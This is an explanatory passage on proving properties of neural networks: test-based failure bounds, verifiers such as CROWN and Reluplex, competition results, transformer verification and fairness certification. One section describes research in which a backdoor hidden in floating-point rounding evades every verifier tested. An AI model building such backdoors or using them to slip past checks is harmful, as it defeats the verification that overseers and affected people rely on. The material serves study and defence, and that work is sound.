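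All these criteria require white-box access. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes a criterion for software that developers specify in ordinary language. It uses a language model to match tests to the requirements in a prompt, which can reveal requirements that have no test. It cannot reveal a requirement that the developer forgot to write down.

### Stopping at a failure rate

A developer can't convert any of these coverage figures into a probability that the model will fail. Random sampling does bound that probability, as in the earlier example of 1,000 draws without a violation. To find the bound p for any number of tests n, at 95% confidence, set the chance that all n tests pass to 5%:

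(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, a developer who runs 3,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

The developer can turn this into a stopping rule by choosing the highest acceptable failure rate, p, and running 3/p tests. A limit of one failure in a million requires three million tests, and someone or something must judge every answer. A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,750 tests for the 0.1% limit instead of 3,000. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because stopping whenever the results look good makes the bound too optimistic. If a test fails and the developer repairs the model, the count starts again with new tests.

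The tests must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drive show much the same road, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. The tests must also come from the conditions in which the model will be used. Suppose a driving model passes 3,000 tests in summer but fails on 5% of snowy scenes. If a tenth of winter scenes are snowy, its failure rate in winter is 0.5%, five times the 0.1% bound.

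A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If 1% of loan applicants belong to some group, only about 30 of the 3,000 tests will involve them. For that group, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/30, or 10%.

The bound doesn't hold against attackers, because they don't draw their inputs at random. A model that fails on one input in a million has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 random tests. But an attacker who finds a failing input, perhaps by following gradients, can make the model fail on every request by submitting that input each time. More random tests would lower the bound on p, but ruling out such an attack requires showing that the model doesn't fail on any input the attacker could submit.

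## Can one prove that no small change to an input alters the answer?

Random tests and attacks try one input at a time, and most perturbation sets are far too large to try in full. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a small picture can change by up to two steps on the 0–255 scale, the picture has about 10²¹⁴⁷ versions. A *verifier* calculates with whole ranges of inputs instead.

Two neurons are enough to show how. Suppose a bank's model computes a risk score y from an applicant's debt x:

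y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

ReLU(z), the *rectified linear unit*, is max(0, z). The bank approves anyone whose score is below 0.6. One applicant has a debt of 1, and the bank wants to be sure the model would approve them with any debt from 0 to 2. The model would, because the score equals the debt up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that. A person can see this from a graph, but nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to work from the formula.

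### Boxes and lines

*Interval propagation* carries a lowest and a highest value through the network. If x lies between 0 and 2, so does ReLU(x). The second neuron receives an input between −0.5 and 1.5, so its output lies between 0 and 1.5. The highest score these ranges allow is 2 − 0 = 2, and the proof fails because 2 is not below 0.6.

The bound of 2 is correct but much too high. It combines a debt of 2 in the first neuron with a debt of 0.5 or less in the second, and no applicant can have both debts at once. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such errors "stupid mistakes", but adds that such methods work well in practice.

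*Linear relaxation* avoids this mistake by keeping x in the calculation. It replaces each neuron with straight lines that lie above and below its true output. The first neuron needs no approximation, since x is never negative and ReLU(x) is simply x. For the second, let z = x − 0.5. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), whether z is positive or negative. Therefore

y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5) = (1 − α)x + 0.5α.

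The right-hand side is largest at x = 2, where it equals 2 − 1.5α. If the verifier uses 0 as the lower bound on the second neuron (α = 0), the maximum is 2 again. If it uses the line x − 0.5 (α = 1), the maximum is 0.5 and the proof succeeds, as it does for any slope α above about 0.93.

CROWN, a method from 2018, applies this idea to whole networks. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing neurons with lines until it has a bound that depends only on the inputs. The worst case of a linear bound is at a corner of the box, so it is easy to compute. A later version, α-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of these lines. In the example, raising α by 0.1 lowers the bound by 0.15, so gradient steps soon push α to 1. In a deep network, the best slope for one neuron depends on the slopes of the others, and no fixed rule finds them all. The search can safely stop at any time because every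 choice of slopes gives a valid bound.

### Splitting into cases

A verifier can also prove the property by considering the two signs of x − 0.5 separately. If x is at most 0.5, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, then y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. These two cases cover every debt, and the score is below 0.6 in both.

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made this practical for small networks. It searches for a counterexample, here a debt between 0 and 2 with a score of at least 0.6. It writes everything except the ReLUs as linear equations and inequalities, and solves these with a variant of the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. If the solution gives a neuron an output that doesn't match its input, Reluplex adjusts the solution to fix the mismatch, and splits that neuron into two cases only if repairs keep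 failing. If every case ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each run.

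Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete. If n neurons could each have either sign, there may be 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. A general shortcut is unlikely, as one benchmark in the competition illustrates. It turns logic puzzles into ReLU networks, so that a puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the network produce a certain output. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do.

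Most real problems are easier than the worst case, and *branch and bound* takes advantage of this. The verifier first finds a bound that is quick to compute. If the bound proves the property, the verifier stops. If not, it splits the problem in two, bounds each half, and keeps splitting any part that remains undecided. Neurons that keep the same sign over the whole box, like the first one in the example, never need a split. Given enough time, this procedure settles every case for a ReLU network, so it is complete as well as sound.

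A verifier can split the range of an input or the sign of a neuron. Splitting inputs suits networks with few inputs. In the debt example, interval propagation alone completes the proof once the verifier cuts the range of x into 21 equal pieces. But halving the range of every colour value in a small picture would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split neurons.

The condition that defines a branch then has to enter the bound. In the branch where x is at most 0.5, the score is x, and its bound over the original range is still 2. However, 0.5 − x is never negative in this branch, so adding a multiple of it cannot make the bound too low:

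y ≤ x + β(0.5 − x), for any β ≥ 0.

With β = 1, the bound is 0.5. In one dimension, shortening the range of x would be simpler, but a condition on a neuron deep inside a network doesn't correspond to a smaller box of inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts both the slopes α and the multipliers β for thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

### Adding noise

*Randomised smoothing* works on networks far too large for these methods because it uses only the network's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It turns an existing classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, runs f on all the copies and returns the most common answer.

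Let p be the probability that f gives the most common answer on a noisy copy. If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. In the worst case, this lowers the probability of that answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The answer of g can't change while this probability stays above one half, which is true for every r below

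R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

If the tester also knows that the runner-up has a probability of at most q, the radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger. Both radii are straight-line distances, so the region they cover is a ball, not a box.

Suppose f gives the same answer on all of 1,000 noisy copies. If p were below 0.9931, the chance of this would be less than 0.1%, so the tester can use p = 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9931) is about 2.46, noise with σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.62. The corners of a box of radius 2/255 around a small colour picture are √3,072 × 2/255 = 0.43 from its centre, so the ball contains the box. The corners of a box of radius 8/255 are 1.74 from the centre, outside the ball. Getting the same answer on 100,000 copies would raise the radius only to 0.95, so the tester would need stronger noise, and f might then misclassify the pictures.

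The guarantee is probabilistic, because there is a 0.1% chance here that the sampling overstated p. It also applies only to g, and a tiny change may still fool f. The developer therefore has to deploy g, which means running the network many times for every decision.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

Another way to extend the reach of proofs is to change the network. The formula

y = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x)

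gives the same score as the bank's model for every debt from 0 to 2. But here interval propagation works at once. The neuron receives something between −1.5 and 0.5 and outputs something between 0 and 0.5, so y also lies between 0 and 0.5. Two networks can therefore behave identically on a box even though one is much easier to verify.

*Certified training* pushes a network towards weights for which cheap bounds are tight. Adversarial training can underestimate the worst loss, because an attack may miss the worst input. Kohli and colleagues' box bounds can be far too high, which can make the network needlessly cautious and inaccurate. MTL-IBP, a 2024 method, mixes the two:

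loss = (1 − λ) × (loss on the attacked input) + λ × (bound on the worst loss).

The developer chooses λ, and leaves branch and bound to prove what the boxes can't.

Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six image classifiers, each with seven layers, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

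| Pictures and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

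A faster verifier might reverse the order of the two networks at 2/255, where the wide network appears to be less robust than the standard one. If each network were robust on every picture that timed out, certified accuracy would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one.

At 8/255, the best certified accuracy in the table is 35.49%, whereas the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The gap reflects how much accuracy a developer currently gives up to get a proof. It doesn't show that AutoAttack misses 40% of the vulnerable pictures, because the two figures come from different networks. The certified network also classifies far fewer unaltered pictures correctly than the leaderboard model.

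### How far proofs reach in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools gain 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lose 150 for a wrong result. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, with α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The table shows five of the tools.

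| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

Vibecheck came second. Wehbe and Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which did most of the work. Vibecheck combines most of the known techniques with a fast branch-and-bound solver, and it beat tools that research groups had been improving for years.

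SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. So attacks are enough to find most violations in these benchmarks, and the more elaborate methods help mainly in proving that no violation exists.

The winner settled 94% of the instances, but this overstates what verifiers can do with a typical network. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. People who propose benchmarks also choose properties that current tools might be able to settle.

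The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million, but the competition included only 18 instances of it, and some of these allowed only one pixel to change. Some image generators had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. When every colour value could change, the networks were mostly smaller. For example, the CIFAR-100 classifiers had 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

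Memory also limits verification, because standard tools keep a network's weights and all the coefficients of its bounds on a single GPU. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread both over several GPUs by adapting techniques used to train large models.

### Transformers and language models

Language models are *transformers*, whose distinctive component, *attention*, is hard to bound. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, but attention computes how much each word should influence another by multiplying two numbers, q and k, that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes transformer verification as still at a very early stage.

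If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most q and also at most k. Either bound is linear, but earlier verifiers always used the same one, even where the other was lower. The smaller of the two is

q − ReLU(q − k),

which has the same form as the bank's risk score. A verifier can therefore choose a slope for this ReLU just as it does for a neuron. Liu and colleagues tried this on 1,400 tasks with ten small transformers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and got tighter bounds on most of them, at some cost in time. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also propose adjustable bounds for these products.

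Attention then uses a function called *softmax* to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the words' values. Suppose there are 20 words and the verifier knows a range for each score. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, prove that the average is largest when every score is at either the top or the bottom of its range, which leaves about a million combinations. They also show that the combination with the largest average gives the highest scores to all words whose values are above some cutoff and the lowest scores to the rest. After sorting the words by value, the verifier has to check only about 20 combinations. No verifier that knows only the ranges of the scores can compute a tighter bound.

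The transformers these tools handle are tiny. The two vision transformers in VNN-COMP have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. The team that supplied them simplified the design to make verification feasible.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a much larger model, the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. One claim they tested came from earlier researchers, who had identified two attention heads in the first layer that attend to an earlier copy of the same name. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and asked whether each head would still focus mainly on the same word if the numbers representing the words shifted by up to 0.0005. They could prove this for one head in all 60 sentences, and for the other in only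 one.

The largest shift in the study, 0.002, is only a few per cent of the distance to the nearest other word, so the certificates don't apply to word replacements. The certificates for the first layer rest on an exact calculation, but those for the whole network rely on an error estimated from samples and then doubled for safety, which is weaker than a proof.

Developers can also leave the language model out of the proof. In the sentence benchmark from VNN-COMP, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to sort sentences into two classes. It can, for example, recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a chatbot. The verifier draws a box around many paraphrases of a sentence and tries to prove that the small network gives the same answer for every point in the box. Such a network could filter inputs to a larger system, but the proof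 does not cover paraphrases that fall outside the box.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the usual 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, while calculating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to refute the results of two verifiers.

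Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) turned this into a more general attack. They built such sums into a neuron that switches a backdoor on or off depending on which computer runs the network. Their digit classifier was right 98.11% of the time with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on. One version, on the same GPU and software, failed when given pictures one at a time but worked when given batches of ten, because the batch size changed the order of additions.

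The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed a backdoor that reacts to the precision of the numbers and the best hidden of three that react to the order of additions. The latter never switched on in the eight environments the researchers tried, but other hardware could trigger it. More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the proof would be correct for a network computed exactly, while the bank runs one that rounds its calculations.

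An attacker built these networks to deceive. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much rounding matters otherwise. The method in question computes a number L that limits how fast the gap between the top score and any other score can shrink as the input moves. It certifies an input if

gap > L × ε.

If the gap is 3, L = 8 and ε = 0.3, the gap can shrink by at most 2.4, so the answer can't change. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates at the radii researchers normally use.

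Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the accuracy stayed at 98.33%. But rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and 24 of the 9,549 certificates were false. After similar changes to a CIFAR-10 classifier, 7.9% of its certificates were false.

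Murray's new check requires the gap to exceed L × ε plus an allowance for the largest possible rounding error. It rejected every false certificate from these experiments and few valid ones, except on CIFAR-10, and took milliseconds per input. It applies to simple layered networks and assumes standard rounding rules. A bank that trains its own model therefore faces little risk from rounding at normal radii, but a bank that downloads a model from a stranger needs a check like Murray's.

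A more direct response is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict on 11% of them and the wrong one on 3%, and they couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

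### Who checks the verifier?

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026 returned at least one incorrect result. One new entrant, Agate, returned 955, which its developer blames partly on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The organisers can easily detect a false counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. Some benchmarks therefore contain planted violations that ordinary attacks rarely find.

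Rounding complicates even checking a counterexample. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the stated limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to obey the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output misses them by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but the organisers don't use it to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

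A better safeguard is for the verifier to output its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that proving a whole verifier correct is usually impractical, but a small checker can be simple enough to verify. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the usual proof format, a tree that branches at every split and has a short argument at the end of each branch.

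The tree for the bank's model has one split. Where x is at most 0.5, the score is x, so a counterexample would need x to be at least 0.6. Adding the inequalities x ≤ 0.5 and −x ≤ −0.6 gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. Where x is at least 0.5, the score is exactly 0.5, so a counterexample would need 0.6 ≤ 0.5. Any set of linear inequalities without a solution can be combined into such a contradiction, a result known as the Farkas lemma. The verifier records which multiple of each inequality to use, and the checker only has to multiply and add.

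Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker of this kind for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and formally verified the checker itself. The proofs can be enormous because the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out. But the argument at the end of each branch can be short. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that this argument never needs more than d + 1 inequalities for a problem with d variables, and uses exact fractions so that rounding can't affect the check.

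VNN-COMP doesn't yet require such proofs, though its organisers want to in the long run. The proofs would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, since a user could rely on its results without trusting code that an AI wrote. But they still describe the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so a developer also needs to allow for rounding before applying them to the deployed network.

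## Can a model be proved fair?

A robustness proof covers small changes to one applicant's data, whereas a fairness proof has to cover everyone who might apply. A fairness proof can show that the model gives the same answer to any two people who differ only in a protected attribute. Alternatively, it can show that groups receive loans or jobs at similar rates, which depends on who applies as well as on the model.

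### Two copies of one network

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, explain the first problem with a tiny hiring network. It takes an interview score s from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex g (0 for women, 1 for men) and their years of experience e from 0 to 5, and computes

o = 0.2 × ReLU(2s + 0.5g + 1.2e) − ReLU(−0.2s + 0.7g + 0.4e).

The network hires anyone for whom o is above zero. A woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience gets 0.12, and an otherwise identical man gets −0.48, so the network is unfair to him.

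To search for such pairs, a verifier can use the two-copy method from *CertiFair*. Both copies share the same s and e, but each has its own g. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, write out the weights of the combined network. Let P be the first-layer weights for the protected attributes and N those for everything else. The combined network takes the protected attributes of the first person, the shared attributes, and the protected attributes of the second person, in that order. Its first-layer weights are

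[ P  N  0 ]
[ 0  N  P ]

The zeros keep each person's protected attributes out of the other copy. The later layers are two separate copies of the original ones, and a final step compares their answers. The original network discriminates against someone exactly when some input to the combined network makes the two answers differ.

Proving fairness is harder than proving local robustness. In a small box around one applicant, many neurons keep the same sign, so the verifier never has to split them. In a fairness proof, the shared attributes take every possible value, so far fewer neurons have a fixed sign. There are also twice as many neurons, because the verifier has to compare two copies of the network. Running a robustness verifier on a single copy wouldn't help, because it would try to prove that the network gives everybody the same answer. When Kim and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN a network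 combining both copies, it found a violation within seconds and stopped. One violation doesn't show whether the network mistreats one possible applicant in a trillion or half of them.

### Dividing the applicants into boxes

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, make the problem manageable in three steps:

1. Fairify cuts the range of each attribute into pieces. One of the resulting boxes might contain people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. The census data gives 16,000 boxes.
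2. Within each box, it uses interval propagation to find neurons whose input can never rise above zero. These always output 0, so Fairify deletes them. It then checks the remaining neurons one at a time with a solver and deletes any others that are always inactive.
3. It passes both copies of the smaller network to Z3, an SMT solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Z3 has 100 seconds per box.

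If Z3 runs out of time, Fairify also deletes neurons that stayed inactive for 1,000 simulated applicants and tries again. This may change the network slightly, so any proof holds only for the pruned version, which the developer would have to deploy.

Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks trained on three datasets: German Credit, the census data, and a Portuguese bank's marketing records. Without pruning, Z3 settled only one network in 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 in 30 minutes each, and three of the other six when given an hour. It found violations in all 22 and left the other three undecided, so it did not prove any network fair as a whole. It did prove that some networks had no violations within particular boxes, including 199 of the 201 boxes for one German Credit network.

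Since networks nearly always fail when checked over the whole input space, FairQuant measures how much of that space passes. For each box, it computes one range of the output o for women and another for men. If both ranges are above zero, or both below, the network is fair to everyone in the box. If one is above and the other below, every pair in the box is a violation. Otherwise, FairQuant halves the box along the attribute that seems to affect the output most and checks each half.

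The hiring network has 30 possible pairs. Over all of them, the output range is −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.37 for men, which is too wide to show whether any pair is fair. FairQuant then splits the pairs by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men, so the network hires everyone with these scores, and FairQuant certifies 12 of the 30 pairs (40%) as fair. The next split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3, bringing the total to 60%. Checking the remaining 12 pairs by hand reveals six violations, so the true share of fair pairs is 80%. FairQuant's certified share is always a lower bound on the true share.

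Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on the 25 Fairify networks and on seven that they trained on Compas, some of them much larger. The table shows the shares of the input space for each dataset.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden neurons | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% |
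| Census, sex | 12 | 10–200 | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% |
| Compas, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% |

FairQuant found violations in all 32 networks. Some of them show 0% in the "proved unfair" column because it counts only boxes where every pair is a violation. No run took longer than about eight minutes, and the limit was 30. On the same census networks, Fairify certified less than 1% of the space.

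The number of attributes mattered more than the number of neurons. Compas has six attributes, and FairQuant settled the whole space for a network with 10,000 neurons in under two minutes. The census data has 13, and 81% of the space was still undecided for a network with only 128 neurons. FairQuant halves a box at most 20 times, which is fewer than two halvings per attribute when there are a dozen to divide. After 15 halvings, it also stops dividing any box in which a few random samples include a violation. The whole box then counts as undecided, even if the network treats most people in it fairly.

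### Paths, scores and a doubtful proof

Huang and colleagues' tool, PyFair, uses *concolic* testing, which combines concrete and symbolic execution. It runs the combined network on one input and records which neurons were active. It then switches one neuron's recorded state and uses a solver to look for an input that produces the new pattern. If it exhausts every feasible pattern without finding a violation, the network is fair. PyFair found violations in 15 of 17 networks. It also found them in a census network that discriminated against 9.33% of sampled people and in three retrained versions with rates between 1.00% and 2.61%.

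To see whether PyFair could prove fairness, the researchers set every weight leading from age to zero in five German Credit networks, so the networks ignored age. PyFair proved this for the two smallest, which had 9 and 10 hidden neurons, but timed out after 30 minutes on the other three. Checking for zero weights would have shown that all five ignore age, but it wouldn't help with a network that uses age internally even though its outputs never depend on it.

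*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced HyFair, which uses mixed-integer programming. Each neuron gets a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on whether the neuron is active, and the solver searches for the largest gap between the two copies' scores. HyFair counts a gap above 0.05 as a violation, even if both people get the same answer. Such gaps would matter to a bank that charges riskier borrowers more interest.

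HyFair also measures how many different outcomes one person can receive. It tries every combination of the person's protected attributes, divides the range of scores from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bands, and counts how many bands the resulting scores fall into. For six of the 12 census networks, it found someone whose scores fell into all 20. Such extreme cases can be rare. In another census network, the maximum was 19, and on average only about four of the 2,245 violations in a run reached it. Ranking violations by this number gives developers a better place to start than an unsorted list of thousands.

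Akash and colleagues write that they certified two of the bank networks as fair, but their table lists violations that Fairify found in both. For one of them, Fairify found people whose versions reached about five bands, which is impossible if no gap exceeds 0.05. FairQuant, which counts changed answers, found more than 5,000 violations in each network. The solver may have found no violations within its 100-second limit, which would not prove the networks fair.

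### A percentage of whom?

FairQuant's percentages give equal weight to every possible applicant. One German Credit network has over 435 trillion possible applicants, while the dataset has 1,000 real ones. If a tool certifies 95% of the space, all the real applicants could still be in the other 5%. For the hiring network, the first two splits guarantee fair treatment to anyone with an interview score of 3 or more, which is little use to a company if most of its applicants score 1 or 2.

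The best evidence on how far the two shares differ comes from Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*. They studied random forests, which take a majority vote among many decision trees. Each tree compares attributes with fixed thresholds, so a forest divides the input space into boxes and gives the same answer everywhere within a box. Their method first finds a set of boxes that contains every violation. It then builds short conditions that avoid these boxes, starting with single comparisons and combining them as needed. For example, if a tree approves anyone with savings above $5,000 and considers sex only for the rest, the condition "savings above $5,000" is enough to guarantee that sex doesn't affect the decision for anyone who meets it.

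The forests had 5 to 13 trees, each at most five or six levels deep, and the protected attribute was sex. The table shows the largest share of people whom discrimination could affect, both in real records held back from training and in random inputs.

| Dataset | Real records | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.3–1.4% | 11–35% |
| German Credit | 23–38% | 35–49% |
| Health | 0.8–2.0% | 3–26% |

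On the census data, using the share of all possible inputs would have exaggerated the problem by a factor of more than 20, while on German Credit it would have been roughly right. There is no fixed conversion between that share and the share of real records, so a developer should count how many real records fall inside the certified boxes. To check the model's treatment of an applicant whose details are already known, a developer only needs to change the protected attribute and run the model again. A proof is useful for people who haven't applied yet. The share of current applicants it covers is a reasonable estimate of the share of future applicants it will cover, if the two populations are similar.

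Violations can also involve implausible inputs. Biswas and Rajan's example pair is two versions of an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week.

Calzavara and colleagues also found that, on the census and health data, the ten most useful conditions were enough to prove fairness for around 90% of the real test records. A bank could give a short list like this to a regulator, who could read it without knowing anything about verification.

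### Equal rates in an assumed population

A model can pass all these tests and still favour one group. The hiring program used earlier to demonstrate Remi comes from *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017). The program ignores ethnicity, so it satisfies individual fairness, but its hiring rates depend on who applies.

FairSquare, the tool in that paper, therefore needs a *population model*, a short program that generates imaginary applicants. In the example, experience follows a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 5, and the minority's college ranks are again five places worse. The fairness requirement is that the minority's hiring rate be more than 0.9 times everyone else's.

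The applicants the program hires form a region in the space of possible applicants, and the hiring rate is the volume of that region, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. FairSquare computes this volume by filling the region with boxes. Suppose college ranks outside the minority have mean 25 and standard deviation 10. Since the program hires anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is above −5, it hires everyone with a rank of 10 or better and at least six years of experience. About 6.7% of applicants meet the first condition and 78.8% the second, so this one box gives a lower bound of 5.3% on the hiring rate. More boxes raise the bound towards the true rate of about 18.6%, and boxes filled with rejected applicants give an upper bound. FairSquare stops when the bounds on the two groups' rates are tight enough to determine whether their ratio meets the fairness requirement.

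The program fails the requirement here, with a ratio of about 0.48. Albarghouthi and colleagues then multiplied experience by five in the formula, so that it counted for much more than college rank. FairSquare proved that the new program meets the requirement. With the distributions above, its ratio is about 0.95.

That proof depends on the assumed gap of five places. If the real gap is ten, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.89, and the program fails. The bank couldn't discover this from the proof, which is correct for the assumed population. A careful tester would repeat the calculation for a range of plausible populations.

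Exact volumes are also slow to compute. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) reports that the largest network in FairSquare's benchmarks had 37 parameters. The paper's tool, VeriFair, instead draws random people from the population model and needs only the outputs of the model being tested. Suppose it estimates hiring rates of 0.50 and 0.44, each within 0.01. The ratio is then at least 0.43/0.51, or about 0.84, which establishes that it exceeds 0.8. VeriFair keeps drawing people until its estimates are precise enough to decide. Ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow under this stopping rule, so it uses bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. It may never stop if the true ratio is exactly 0.8.

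The result is not strictly a proof, but the chance of error can be tiny. For a sample of fixed size, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2m²),

where m is the margin and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With m = 0.01, n is about 18,400 for δ = 5% and 118,600 for δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Near-certainty therefore costs only about six times as many simulated people. VeriFair checked a network with about 16 million parameters, which classifies sketches, in 697 seconds with an error probability of 10⁻¹⁰. An audit of real people could rarely afford so large a sample. But the 10⁻¹⁰ covers only bad luck in sampling, and a mistake in the population model is far more likely.

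### Certifying a secret model

FairQuant and Fairify need the model's weights, which a bank may refuse to reveal. The bank could let a regulator query the model instead, but might then use a different one for its customers. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems with cryptography.

The regulator first tests the hidden model on sample records using *secure computation*, which lets two parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. If the gap between groups is small enough, the regulator signs a *hash* of the model, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to reproduce with a different model. When a customer applies for a loan, a second secure computation checks that the bank's model matches the signed hash and returns the decision. The bank doesn't learn the customer's data, and the customer learns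 only the decision and that the regulator certified the model.

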